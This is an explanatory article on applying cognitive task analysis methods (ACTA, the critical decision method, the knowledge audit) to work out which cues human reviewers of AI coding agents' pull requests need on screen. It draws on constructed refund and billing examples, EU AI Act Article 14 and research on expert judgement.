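# Using cognitive task analysis to specify what human reviewers of AI outputs need to see

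## What reviewers of AI outputs do, and what cognitive task analysis offers them

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of interview and observation methods for finding out what skilled people notice, judge and decide while they work. Researchers have used it in jobs such as firefighting and critical-care nursing, where an observer sees little of the thinking behind good work. Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) is a streamlined version developed in the 1990s for practitioners with no background in psychology. Both can help in designing a screen for reviewing AI outputs, because the designer needs to know what a good reviewer looks for.

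In a constructed example, a developer at an online shop asks an AI coding agent, which plans and writes software changes largely on its own, to stop the refund page from freezing. The agent changes fourteen files and submits them for approval as a pull request. The developer's screen shows the agent's summary, the changed lines (the "diff") and a green mark showing that all automated tests passed. In the eleventh file, a new line makes the shop's software resend a refund request if the payment company hasn't answered within five seconds. If the first request arrived and only the answer was slow, the customer may get the money twice. The payment company can prevent this only if both requests carry the same identifier, and the new code doesn't attach one. The tests can't reveal the problem because they run against a stand-in for the payment company that always answers immediately.

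The shop could truthfully report that a human checked this change even if the developer never thought about identifiers. "A human checks it" specifies who looks and when, but somebody still has to work out what that person must see to catch the fault.

Developers report difficulties of this sort. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63% of developers said they compared an agent's code with the requirements and 56% said they inspected diffs. About half (51%) found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. These figures are developers' own accounts and do not measure how many faults they missed. There is little direct evidence. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), studies of code repositories have found that many agent-written pull requests get no human review,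 but these studies offer little insight into how individual reviewers assess the rest.

### The parts of a review

The developer in the refund case is a *reviewer*, a person who checks an AI system's output or actions and can accept, correct or stop them. The missing identifier is a *cue*, a piece of information that a person uses to judge a situation. The reviewer uses this and other cues to form a *judgement*, here about whether it is safe to repeat a refund request. The judgement matters at a *decision point*, a moment when the reviewer must choose what to do next, such as approving the change, sending it back or opening the payment company's documentation.

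Some developers would stop at the eleventh file because they have dealt with double payments before. They have *practised judgement*, which is skill at a task built up through many cases whose outcomes the person learned. Learning the outcomes matters because a developer who approves a thousand agent-written changes and never hears which of them broke something may gain little beyond experience of approving. An *expert* is a person whose judgement on the task has proved good, not just someone who has done it for a long time.

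A reviewer can err by letting a faulty output through, called a *miss* in signal detection, or by objecting to a sound one, called a *false alarm*. Catching a faulty output is a *hit*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a multidisciplinary framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which the reviewer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, 10 of them faulty, and the developer objects to 8 of the faulty ones and 18 of the sound ones. The hit rate is 80%, but 18 of the 26 objections are mistaken, and colleagues will soon stop taking the objections seriously. A screen that makes every change look alarming could produce these figures. The designer therefore has to find cues that separate faulty outputs from sound ones, which is harder than finding cues that raise suspicion.

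Gaube and colleagues ask three questions about any monitoring arrangement, namely whether the right information is available to the reviewer, whether the reviewer detects it, and whether the reviewer interprets it correctly. The refund review can fail on each count. The payment company's rule about repeated requests may not be on the screen. If it is, the developer may still miss the line that breaks it among hundreds of others. Or the developer may read that line carefully and mistake it for a sensible precaution against a slow network.

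The first failure calls for a new source of information, the second calls for a better layout or an alert, and the third calls for training or an explanation of why the cue matters. A designer who cannot tell which failure is occurring may add more information to a screen when the reviewer already overlooks what it shows.

The framework gives general examples of cues, such as violations of domain-specific rules and discrepancies between an output and a valid outside benchmark. It does not specify which rule or benchmark the designer of a refund screen should use, and Gaube and colleagues list the choice and presentation of signals among the open challenges. They also set conditions for intervening that no choice of cues can supply, such as the authority to act and an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances.

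### What the EU AI Act requires

European law already describes the reviewer's job for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside that class, but the wording shows how far a legal requirement goes towards specifying a screen. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* obliges the provider, the company that develops the system, to supply it in such a way that the people who oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

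- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

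These are abilities of a person, and Article 14 specifies very little about the means of supporting them. It calls for "appropriate human-machine interface tools", mentions whatever interpretation tools and methods are available, and provides for a "stop" button or similar procedure. A screen could have all of these and still leave out the one cue the judgement depends on. In a talk summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg also notes that the Act "contains few specifications regarding technical design", so the provider has to determine which oversight measures are appropriate.

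This is defensible, because one article has to cover both diagnostic software and recruitment tools, and a legislator could hardly list the cues for each. Technical standards are the natural place for more detail, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Even once the standards exist, someone would have to decide what counts as success, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear criteria for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem.

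The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the standards were late, and Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside the regulated products covered by Annex I. Providers therefore have a year or more to work out what their reviewers need to see.

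In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the sharper criticism that governance frameworks list the abilities an overseer must have but hardly address whether a real person could exercise them at every decision. They describe how a person who approves an agent's actions has to assess each decision point as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended results, follow a plan of many steps and keep track of what the agent has already done, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In the refund case, a reviewer who relied on the tests in this way would miss the problem.

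Their position paper argues more broadly that prolonged use of AI systems wears away the skills that oversight depends on, drawing on evidence from many settings, some of it early. Their narrower point about governance frameworks does not depend on that thesis. Anyone can confirm it for Article 14 by reading the text, which requires the provider to "enable" the reviewer but contains no test of whether a competent person could do what the article lists with the screen and time available. To find that out, someone has to study the review itself.

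### How cognitive task analysis differs from a list of steps

A list of the steps reviewers take can be accurate and still useless for deciding what the screen should show. For the refund review, the list might be: open the pull request, read the summary, check that the tests passed, scroll through the diff, leave comments, and approve. A developer who catches the double refund and a developer who misses it may both follow all of these steps in the same order.

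*Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) contrasts behavioural and cognitive task analysis. Behavioural methods are good at cataloguing the type and sequence of actions, but they reveal little about how a person diagnoses a problem, assesses a situation, identifies the critical cue or chooses a course of action. Cognitive task analysis investigates these by asking what the person noticed, what it meant to them, what else they considered and where someone with less experience would have gone wrong.

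Laura Militello, who led the development of ACTA, traces the history of cognitive task analysis in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2026). The term first appeared in the late 1970s, as machines took over physical and repetitive tasks and left people with the work that called for judgement. Methods that recorded only visible behaviour missed more and more of the job. Several research communities developed their own techniques, more or less independently, and Militello cites a later review that classified over 100 of them. ACTA came out of naturalistic decision making, a movement that began with a meeting of researchers in 1989. Its members were dissatisfied with laboratory experiments in which students solved neatly defined problems. They wanted to know how skilled people make decisions in their own work, when time is short, information is uncertain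 and the outcome matters to them.

### The critical decision method and ACTA

Militello describes the critical decision method as the best-established CTA method. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying the commanders who direct firefighters at fires. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) sets out the procedure. The interviewer and the interviewee first choose a real incident, usually from the previous three months, in which experience made a difference. The interviewee tells the story from start to finish with few interruptions. The interviewer then builds a timeline of events and the information available at each one, and asks where the interviewee's understanding of the situation shifted and which cues shifted it. The final step covers the decision points, the moments when the interviewee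 could have chosen a different course. The interview can take up to two hours.

Klein and MacGregor deliberately chose unusual incidents because many trained people can handle routine cases, so skill shows only in cases the routine doesn't cover. They relied on memory because researchers can't schedule emergencies, and people handling one are seldom willing to think aloud for a researcher. A developer who once stopped a double payment could give this kind of interview, explaining what first looked wrong, what they opened next and why a newcomer would have seen nothing odd.

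The studies of fire commanders also suggested why cues matter so much. Experienced commanders rarely reported comparing options side by side. They recognised a situation as typical of a kind they knew, and this gave them a goal, expectations, cues to watch and a usual response. One commander, who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass, mentally tested the standard harness and then a second piece of standard equipment, and realised that neither would work. The commander then thought of a ladder belt, imagined the rescue through to the end and went ahead. If reviewers work in a similar way, a screen that offers every possible action but hides the telling detail will fail them. However, the commanders worked under severe time pressure, and a developer with an afternoon to read a pull request may reason more deliberately.

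Methods of this kind took long training to learn and a great deal of time to carry out. The US Navy's course designers had neither the training nor the time, but they needed to teach more of the judgement involved in a job. In a project that ran from September 1994 to April 1997, Militello and colleagues simplified the approach into ACTA, which consists of three interviews and a table. The *task diagram* splits a task into three to six steps and marks those that need difficult thinking. In the *knowledge audit*, the interviewer asks for examples of each kind of expertise, the cues involved and the reasons novices struggle. In the *simulation interview*, the interviewer presents a hard scenario and asks about each decision point. The *cognitive demands table* then combines the answers into difficult elements, reasons for the difficulty, common errors, and cues and strategies. The team designed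 ACTA for developing courses and left its adaptation to interface design for future research. ACTA also depends on interviews with people who already do the task well, and such people may be hard to find for the review of AI outputs.

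## Choosing the review task and finding out whether anyone is expert at it

Before planning any ACTA interviews, an analyst must find out whether anyone is expert at the review task. "Reviewing AI outputs" is too broad a task for a single answer, because a developer may be very good at judging whether a change will slow the shop's website but poor at judging whether it will let an attacker in.

Militello and colleagues choose the task based on the project's goals, and add that the method is most valuable for tasks that demand a good deal of thought. The Navy course designers they consulted said they could easily tell which courses involved difficult mental skills and were critical enough to justify the work. An analyst can choose a review task in the same way, by looking for one where a missed fault has serious consequences and people who follow the same steps reach different verdicts.

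### A billing function to review

Suppose that the online shop from the refund case also sells to businesses and bills them once a month. In this constructed example, a developer asks the coding agent for a function that adds up each customer's charges. Every charge has one of three statuses, and the function must treat each differently:

- *approved*: the customer owes the money, so the amount goes on the bill;
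- *refunded*: the shop has taken the goods back, so the bill must show the charge and an equal credit;
- *cancelled*: the sale never went through, so the charge must not appear at all.

The agent's function adds up all charges except cancelled ones, so the shop would bill customers for goods they had returned. The developer sees the agent's summary, about sixty changed lines, and a green mark showing that the tests passed. The tests include approved and cancelled charges but no refunded ones. The developer must decide whether to merge the function into the shop's main code or send it back.

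A test with one refunded charge would expose the fault immediately, but somebody has to notice that no such test exists. The analyst wants to know how a good reviewer notices this and whether the shop employs such a reviewer.

### The two conditions for expertise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein, who developed the critical decision method, studied its successes. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) concludes that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are signs a person could identify that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick,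 clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular infants and identified cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings.

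Stock traders fail the first condition. If public information could predict a share's future price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein therefore expect a detailed study of how professionals think to yield useful cues more often from nurses or fire commanders than from traders. A trader can probably describe cues as fluently as a nurse can, so an ACTA interview alone won't reveal that the trader's cues are worthless.

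A valid environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose hands they played well, but good play improves the odds, so players can learn it. Likewise, a reviewer can use cues that sometimes mislead, as long as they indicate a fault more often than chance.

The interviewee's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure of each verdict, even though results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make people too sure. An agent's pull request could easily have this effect. The same agent wrote the summary, the code and the tests, so all three may agree because they share one mistake.

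### Tasks on which experts do well or badly

The psychologist James Shanteau argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that research on experts had reached conflicting conclusions because its two main traditions studied different tasks in different domains. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in static subjects such as physics.

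Shanteau found that livestock judges, test pilots, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Experts tended to do well when what they were judging did not change, when they judged things rather than behaviour, and when problems repeated and could be broken into parts. Feedback and objective ways of analysing the problem also helped.

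By these criteria, the billing review looks promising. The code doesn't change while the developer reads it, the developer can examine each status separately, and running the function gives an objective answer. Watching agents at work is less promising, because the reviewer has to judge behaviour that keeps changing and may never see the same situation twice.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared among both the good and the poor performers. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule. Auditors, who also check other people's work, may be skilled with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Bonner (1990) noted in *Experience Effects in Auditing* that studies of experienced auditors had produced mixed results, and suggested that knowledge of a specific task may help more with some parts of a judgement, such as selecting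 cues, than with others.

*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) compared weather forecasts of temperature and precipitation and found much greater differences between the tasks than between the forecasters. The choice of review task may therefore matter more than the choice of reviewer.

### What to ask about the reviewer's feedback

An analyst can turn these findings into questions for the team that runs the review:

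- How often does a reviewer learn that an accepted output was wrong?
- How soon does the news arrive, and does it identify what the reviewer missed?
- Do the same kinds of fault recur?
- What does the reviewer learn about outputs that they rejected?

Rough numbers help with the first question. Suppose a developer reviews 20 agent-written changes a week, one of which is faulty, and catches half of the faults. About 26 a year get through. If the team traces a quarter of these back to the review and tells the developer, the developer hears about six or seven missed faults a year, spread over many kinds. Someone else may have fixed the rest without mentioning it.

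The number of lessons a reviewer needs depends on the task. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate of 10,000 hours for a chess master, but point out that a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. Six lessons might be plenty if they all concern the same billing mistake, but would teach little if the mistakes were unrelated. A new version of the agent may also stop making the familiar mistakes and start making others.

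A developer can learn the wrong lesson from rejecting an output. Suppose the developer sends back a correct change, the agent rewrites it, and the new version works. The developer may conclude that the objection was right. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments in which people learn wrong intuitions from experience. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

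The answers may also show that the task doesn't need a human's judgement. Kahneman and Klein argue that algorithms do better than people in highly predictable settings, where an occasional lapse of attention is the main danger. If the shop's rules list every status a charge can have, a program can check that the tests cover each one. The reviewer's time is better spent on cases the rules don't cover.

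### Three classes of review task

Review tasks fall into three classes, according to where the reviewer's skill comes from.

**The reviewer has practised judgement on the same material.** A radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of a scan will usually have read many similar scans without AI, and learned from biopsies, operations or later scans which readings were right. An analyst can use applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA) here, after checking that the radiologist did learn the outcomes for the condition being reviewed. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* cautions that diagnostic accuracy may be hard to confirm where no definitive test exists. The analyst will also learn more from the interviews about reading scans than about the AI system's characteristic errors, which the radiologist may have met only recently.

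**The reviewer's skill comes from related work.** The developer in the billing example has learned to write code and to review colleagues' code. Much of that skill should carry over to reviewing the agent's work, since a refunded charge needs a credit whether a person or an agent wrote the function. There is also some evidence that catching defects in agents' code is associated with programming skill rather than experience with agents. ACTA is still worth using, but the analyst should treat each cue as a hypothesis until reviewers have tried it on faults that agents actually make.

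Some review tasks may have no experts. For example, one person might supervise hundreds of agents at once, deciding which to inspect and when to stop one. Someone could do that job for a year and learn little if most failures came to light too late or not at all. Skill at supervising a few agents may not carry over to hundreds either. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment on simulated air traffic control in which a measure of judgement quality fell as the number of aircraft rose. When there is no expert to interview, the analyst needs other methods to specify the screen and should not present an experienced supervisor's opinions as expert cues.

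A review can call for more than one class of judgement. A developer who has maintained the shop's billing code for years may have practised judgement about what each status means, but only borrowed judgement about what an agent is likely to leave out. The analyst should classify each judgement separately and record its class beside any cue that comes from that judgement.

### Why skill at producing work may not carry over to checking it

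Organisations often choose reviewers for their skill at producing the work. Producing and checking share some knowledge but make different demands. Kahneman and Klein report that grandmasters who couldn't find a brilliant chess move could see that it was right once a stronger player led them through it. So a person may recognise good work that they couldn't have produced.

People can also fail to make a check they could easily do. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. Adding the two prices would show them the mistake, since the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at some top American universities got it wrong, as did up to 90% at less selective ones. These students failed to check their own first thought rather than someone else's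 work, but a plausible answer from an agent may discourage checking in the same way.

A reviewer checking a colleague's work has cues that may be missing when checking an agent's. The reviewer may know that one colleague is careless with dates and that another writes untidy code when unsure, and can ask what the colleague had in mind. An agent may write equally tidy code whether or not it has handled every case, so tidiness stops being a useful cue. A reviewer who still relies on it is answering the easier question of whether the code looks professional, not the harder one of whether the bill will be right. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar error among baseball scouts, who had plenty of opportunity to learn but gave too much weight to a player's appearance.

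Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. A developer who reads a colleague's code closely may skim an agent's, so a good record of reviewing people's code doesn't guarantee a good record of reviewing an agent's.

### Selecting people to interview

In *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, Hoffman (2005) lists three ways to establish how proficient someone is: an interview about their career, measures of their performance, and ratings by colleagues. He recommends using more than one. For reviewers, performance on cases with known answers should come first, because it directly tests whether their judgement is good.

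Years of experience are easy to count but are a weaker measure of expertise. Hoffman mentions the rule of thumb that an expert needs ten years of full-time experience, but doubts that it applies in many practical settings. The most senior weather forecasters in one project had 40,000 to 50,000 hours of experience. No one has spent ten years reviewing the work of today's coding agents, so the rule would exclude everyone. Hoffman also advises considering the breadth of a person's experience.

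Reputation is somewhat more informative. Researchers who study experts at work commonly rely on colleagues' judgements, for example that a fire would have spread less if a particular commander had been there. Hoffman cites a study of one organisation in which the person colleagues most often asked for information was not the longest-serving. But colleagues may admire a reviewer for being fast or thorough without knowing what they missed.

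To measure performance, the analyst can collect past changes whose outcomes the shop now knows, hide the outcomes, and ask each candidate which changes they would merge. The set should include sound changes as well as faulty ones, so that a candidate can't succeed by objecting to everything. A small set can rule out a weak candidate but can't rank the good ones reliably. Militello describes a hospital project in which 18 physicians each worked through three simulated cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and one case of something else. They recognised sepsis in 19 of the 54 sepsis cases. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the data were compatible with experts having no advantage.

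When nobody knows the right answers, Weiss and colleagues offer a partial substitute, an index that divides discrimination (how differently a person responds to different cases) by inconsistency (how much the responses vary when the same case returns). It is calculated as the mean square between cases divided by the mean square between repetitions of a case. Suppose one reviewer rates the risk of three changes as 1, 4 and 7, and a month later rates the same changes 3, 6 and 9. This reviewer's index is 9. Another reviewer rates them 3, 4 and 5, then 5, 6 and 7, which gives an index of 1. Both reviewers are equally inconsistent, but the first separates the changes much more clearly.

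A high score on the index is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it, because a reviewer who always distrusts long changes and trusts short ones would also score well. When Weiss and colleagues tried the index on tasks with known answers, its ranking of people correlated only moderately with their accuracy, at 0.46 for 20 students doing mental arithmetic and 0.68 for 12 golfers putting. Closeness to the group's average answer correlated well with accuracy in both tasks, but the researchers warn that people can agree on poor answers.

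It is sensible to plan on interviewing three to five good reviewers. Militello and colleagues recommend interviewing several experts, partly because experts contradict one another. They also report that a typical analysis with the longer critical decision method takes at least six interviews. When they could find only two firefighters and three electronic warfare supervisors for such interviews, the results were too incomplete to use as the standard of comparison they had planned. If the last interview still produces important new cues, the analyst should arrange another.

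Interviewing one or two less experienced people as well provides a contrast. The sepsis team interviewed four interns, four senior trainees and six senior physicians. For the billing function, the analyst might use past changes to test the developers who have maintained the shop's billing code, interview the three or four who do best, and then talk to a newcomer. The analyst can usefully ask each of them which changes they would pass to someone else. Kahneman and Klein observe that people in jobs with clear feedback and direct consequences for error tend to know where their competence ends, so the analyst has reason to question a developer who claims to be able to judge every change.

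## Mapping the review and eliciting cues: the task diagram and the knowledge audit

Once the shop has found three or four developers who review billing changes well, the analyst can start interviewing them. The task diagram identifies the parts of a review that need difficult thinking, and the knowledge audit collects examples of how good reviewers handle those parts, including the cues they use. Militello points out that the ACTA interviews don't have to follow a fixed sequence and that each can be used alone. For a review task, it makes sense to draw the diagram first, because an hour of detailed questions about the wrong part of the review will do little to help the screen's designer.

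### The task diagram

The interviewer chooses the task beforehand and brings a whiteboard or a large sheet of paper. They first ask the interviewee to think about what they do when carrying out the task and to break it into steps. The final wording, which Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge* reproduces, asks for "less than six, but more than three steps". The designers give the limit as three to six, although the wording literally allows only four or five. The interviewer draws the steps in order from left to right, asks which ones need difficult cognitive skills, meaning judgement, assessment and problem solving, and circles those. Militello says this generally takes 20 minutes or less.

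In a sample diagram of a fire commander's work, circles mark the initial assessment and the two searches for victims, but not the debriefing afterwards. The diagram is deliberately crude because, at this stage, the interviewer only needs it to show where to ask more. Militello and colleagues warn that trying to record a person's whole mental model of a task can turn into a search for everything in that person's head.

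The designers changed the procedure after trying it out. In their 1995 interview guide, the interviewer asked people to "decompose this task into subtasks" and then to say which subtasks required the most expertise. In the final version, the interviewer makes the first request in everyday words and asks about difficult thinking in the second. The designers probably made these changes because few people outside research use the word "decompose", and someone who has done a job for years may not regard any of it as expertise.

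The 1995 procedure also had a second round, in which the interviewee split each circled step into three to six smaller ones and marked those as well. The designers dropped it because workshop participants found that the first diagram told them enough and the second round added complexity "with little payoff". Interviewers can still use it when the first diagram has too little detail. *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2020), a manual from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, keeps the second round and allows 30 to 60 minutes for the interview. Developers tend to put most of their thinking about code review into a single step called "read the code", which may justify breaking down only that step.

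Before settling on the task diagram, the team considered concept maps, which are drawings of ideas joined by labelled links. The team had used these maps on several projects and found the information useful. But some researchers had trouble learning the technique, different researchers drew very different maps, and people who hadn't attended the interview found the maps hard to follow. The last problem would matter a good deal for review screens, because the people who build them will rarely have attended the interviews.

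Diagrams from different people are worth comparing. Militello describes a study in which researchers used them to show how clinicians in different health systems varied in how they monitored and counselled patients about bowel cancer screening. Reviewers may vary as much. If one developer starts with the tests and another won't look at them until the end, the designer should know this before building a screen that imposes an order. Dominguez and colleagues advise drawing the work as the interviewee describes it, even if several activities happen at once and can't be drawn as a single sequence.

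Sometimes an interviewee circles no steps as difficult. In the designers' workshops, people struggled to practise ACTA on tasks made up almost entirely of set procedures. If several good reviewers see no difficult step, a checklist or a program could probably handle the task.

### When the interviewee describes doing the work

In AI review, the diagram can describe the wrong task without the analyst noticing, because the interviewee is usually someone who is good at producing the work. If the analyst says "think about what you do when you handle billing", a developer will probably describe writing a billing function: list the charge statuses, decide the rule for each, write the code, write the tests, run them. These steps are accurate, and some are hard, but none involves deciding whether to believe what someone else has produced. A knowledge audit based on this diagram would collect cues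 for designing a function well, and the resulting screen might help the developer write the function again rather than review it.

An interviewer can usually tell from the verbs when someone has mistakenly described producing the output instead of reviewing it. People describing production talk about writing, choosing and building, while people describing a review talk about comparing, looking for things and working out whether something is true.

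The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) addresses a related problem, which is that people asked to help design an automated system know the existing one, which may have no automation. The interviewer therefore begins with a short standard description of the planned system, detailed enough for the interviewee to imagine working with it. The analyst at the shop can also show the developer a real pull request from the agent. The opening prompt is then, "Think about what you do when the agent sends you a finished billing function and you have to decide whether to merge it." The diagram should start when the output arrives and end when the developer accepts it or sends it back.

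Some production steps still belong in a review. A careful developer may work out what the function should do before reading what the agent wrote, to have something to compare it with. The analyst can ask what the developer does with the result. If the developer compares it with the agent's output, the step stays in the diagram.

For the billing function from the constructed example, one of the shop's best reviewers might give these five steps:

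1. Read the request and recall how the shop bills each kind of charge.
2. Read the agent's summary and see which files have changed.
3. Follow each kind of charge through the new code. *(circled)*
4. Decide whether the tests would expose a mistake. *(circled)*
5. Merge the function, or send it back with comments.

This developer has maintained the billing code for years and easily recalls the rules for approved, refunded and cancelled charges, so the first step gets no circle. A newcomer drawing the same five steps would probably circle it. The circles show which steps one person finds mentally demanding, so a step that the best reviewers find easy may still need support on a screen that newcomers also use.

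### The eight probes

The interviewer then uses the knowledge audit to examine the circled steps. Militello explains that the audit grew out of a difficulty with the critical decision method, which starts with finding a rich, challenging incident that suits the study's purpose. New interviewers often can't find one. In the audit, the interviewer instead asks for several short examples, prompting each with a question called a *probe*. Each probe concerns one way experienced people differ from novices, according to research on expertise.

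In response to trials with Navy staff and others, the designers cut the number of probes until the interview fitted into an hour. They also replaced jargon with ordinary language, and they added a sentence or two of explanation before each question because interviewees then gave more concrete answers. For example, before asking about the big picture, the interviewer explains that novices may see only bits and pieces of a situation while experts quickly understand the whole.

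The final version has six basic probes and two optional ones, anomalies and equipment. Militello encourages people to adapt the wording to their field, and an interviewer could put the probes to a reviewer of agent-written code like this:

| Probe | What it seeks | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Past and future | How a situation arose and where it is heading | Have you ever opened a change and known at once how the agent got there and what would go wrong later? |
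| Big picture | The main elements a person keeps track of, and how they affect each other | What do you have to keep in mind about the rest of the system while you read a change? |
| Noticing | Cues and patterns that less experienced people miss | When did something jump out at you that other reviewers had passed over? |
| Job smarts | Ways of working efficiently without cutting corners | What do you do to reach the important lines sooner? |
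| Improvising | Departures from the usual procedure, to solve a problem or take an opportunity | When did you abandon your usual way of reviewing because it didn't suit the change? |
| Self-monitoring | Awareness of one's own performance, and adjustments to it | When did you realise that you had stopped reading properly, and what did you do? |
| Anomalies | Departures from the normal, including expected things that don't happen | When did you notice that something was missing or out of place? |
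| Equipment | Times when a machine misled the person, or nearly did | When did the agent's summary or the tests point one way and your own judgement another? |

The probes overlap. A developer might mention a missing test when asked about noticing, anomalies or equipment, and it doesn't matter which question prompts it. Militello and colleagues expect the probes' usefulness to vary by field, and suggest that a few interviews will show which ones are worth the time. An analyst with only three or four good reviewers has too few interviews to use any for this, so it is sensible to rehearse with another developer first. The designers taught the techniques using very simple tasks, such as baking cookies, so that learners could concentrate on the questions.

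For a review of AI output, the anomalies probe shouldn't be optional. The main signs of the fault in the billing function are the missing credit and the missing test. People who list what they look at will rarely mention something absent unless they are asked about a time when something they expected didn't appear.

### The two follow-up questions

After each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the person used, then what a less experienced person would have got wrong and why. The 1995 guide put the question about novices first, and Dominguez and colleagues still print the questions in that order.

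The revised order probably works better for designing a screen. The interviewee describes the cue while the example is fresh, and the interviewer can then ask whether a novice would have seen it and, if so, known what it meant. The answers help distinguish missing a cue from misreading it. Gaube and colleagues treat these as different failures of monitoring, and the two call for different remedies.

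Cues and strategies are easy to confuse, partly because interviewers record both in the same column of their notes. A cue is something the person perceives, while a strategy is something the person does, often to make a cue perceptible. In a teaching example from the ACTA team, a car mechanic feels the steering wheel shake, which is a cue. The mechanic then plays with the steering to find out whether it shakes only at certain speeds, which is a strategy for getting another cue. The distinction matters to designers because a screen can show a cue directly but may need a control to support a strategy, such as a way to run the function on a charge the developer chooses.

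Interviewees often answer vaguely. McDermott and colleagues suggest that they may be trying not to bore the interviewer, and recommend asking for an example, for more detail or for what makes that part of the job difficult. Dominguez and colleagues recommend interviewing in pairs, since a second interviewer may notice when the interviewee has explained something too briefly. Some of the Navy instructors whom the ACTA team consulted feared that writing down expertise would only produce another list of procedures. The best way to prevent that is to insist on particular events, because an account of one edge case last March gives the analyst usable details that are missing from "I always check the edge cases", which anyone could say.

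A review also needs a question that ACTA doesn't include: what would this have looked like if the output had been sound? For example, a developer may say that a very long function made them suspicious. If most of the agent's sound functions are long too, the cue will produce false alarms.

### What a good answer looks like

Militello and colleagues illustrate the audit with answers from a fire commander about search and rescue. Three of the rows, slightly shortened, are:

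| Example | Cues and strategies | Why it is difficult for novices |
|---|---|---|
| **Past and future.** After an explosion in a strip of offices, search the office areas rather than the source of the explosion. | Safety data sheets tell you about dangerous chemicals and where they are. Start where you are most likely to find victims, with your own safety in mind. | Training tells novices to start at the source and work outwards. They may not look at the data sheets. |
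| **Big picture.** The source of the hazard, likely location of victims, ways in and out, and other hazards. | Senses, communication with others, building owners, data sheets, plans of the building. | Novices get tunnel vision and focus on one thing, such as victims. |
| **Noticing.** The sound of victims breathing. | You and your partner stop, hold your breath and listen. Listen for crying, talking, or people knocking things over. | Your own breathing apparatus and the fire make noise. Novices don't know which sounds to listen for. |

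The row on breathing is the best of the three because it contains a specific cue, an action that makes the cue audible and a physical reason why a beginner would miss it. A designer who has never been to a fire could act on it, for instance by looking for a way to make the apparatus quieter. A designer of a review tool could likewise ask what makes a cue hard to notice. In a change with sixty altered lines, perhaps forty only rename things, and hiding those might help a developer notice the cue, as holding their breath helps the firefighters hear it.

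The row about the explosion shows that a cue can lie outside the scene. The commander learns from a document where the chemicals are, and couldn't find this out by studying the building, however closely. Similarly, a reviewer may need the shop's billing rules, which aren't part of the pull request. In the same row, a novice makes a mistake by following a rule that works for most fires. A new reviewer who has learned to check that the tests pass could make a mistake for the same reason.

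The big-picture row is weaker because a designer can't work out what to show from "senses" and "communication with others". The interviewer could have asked what the commander hears or smells, or what the building's owner might say that would change the plan. An analyst should expect some rows like this and go back over them before the interview ends.

### The equipment probe

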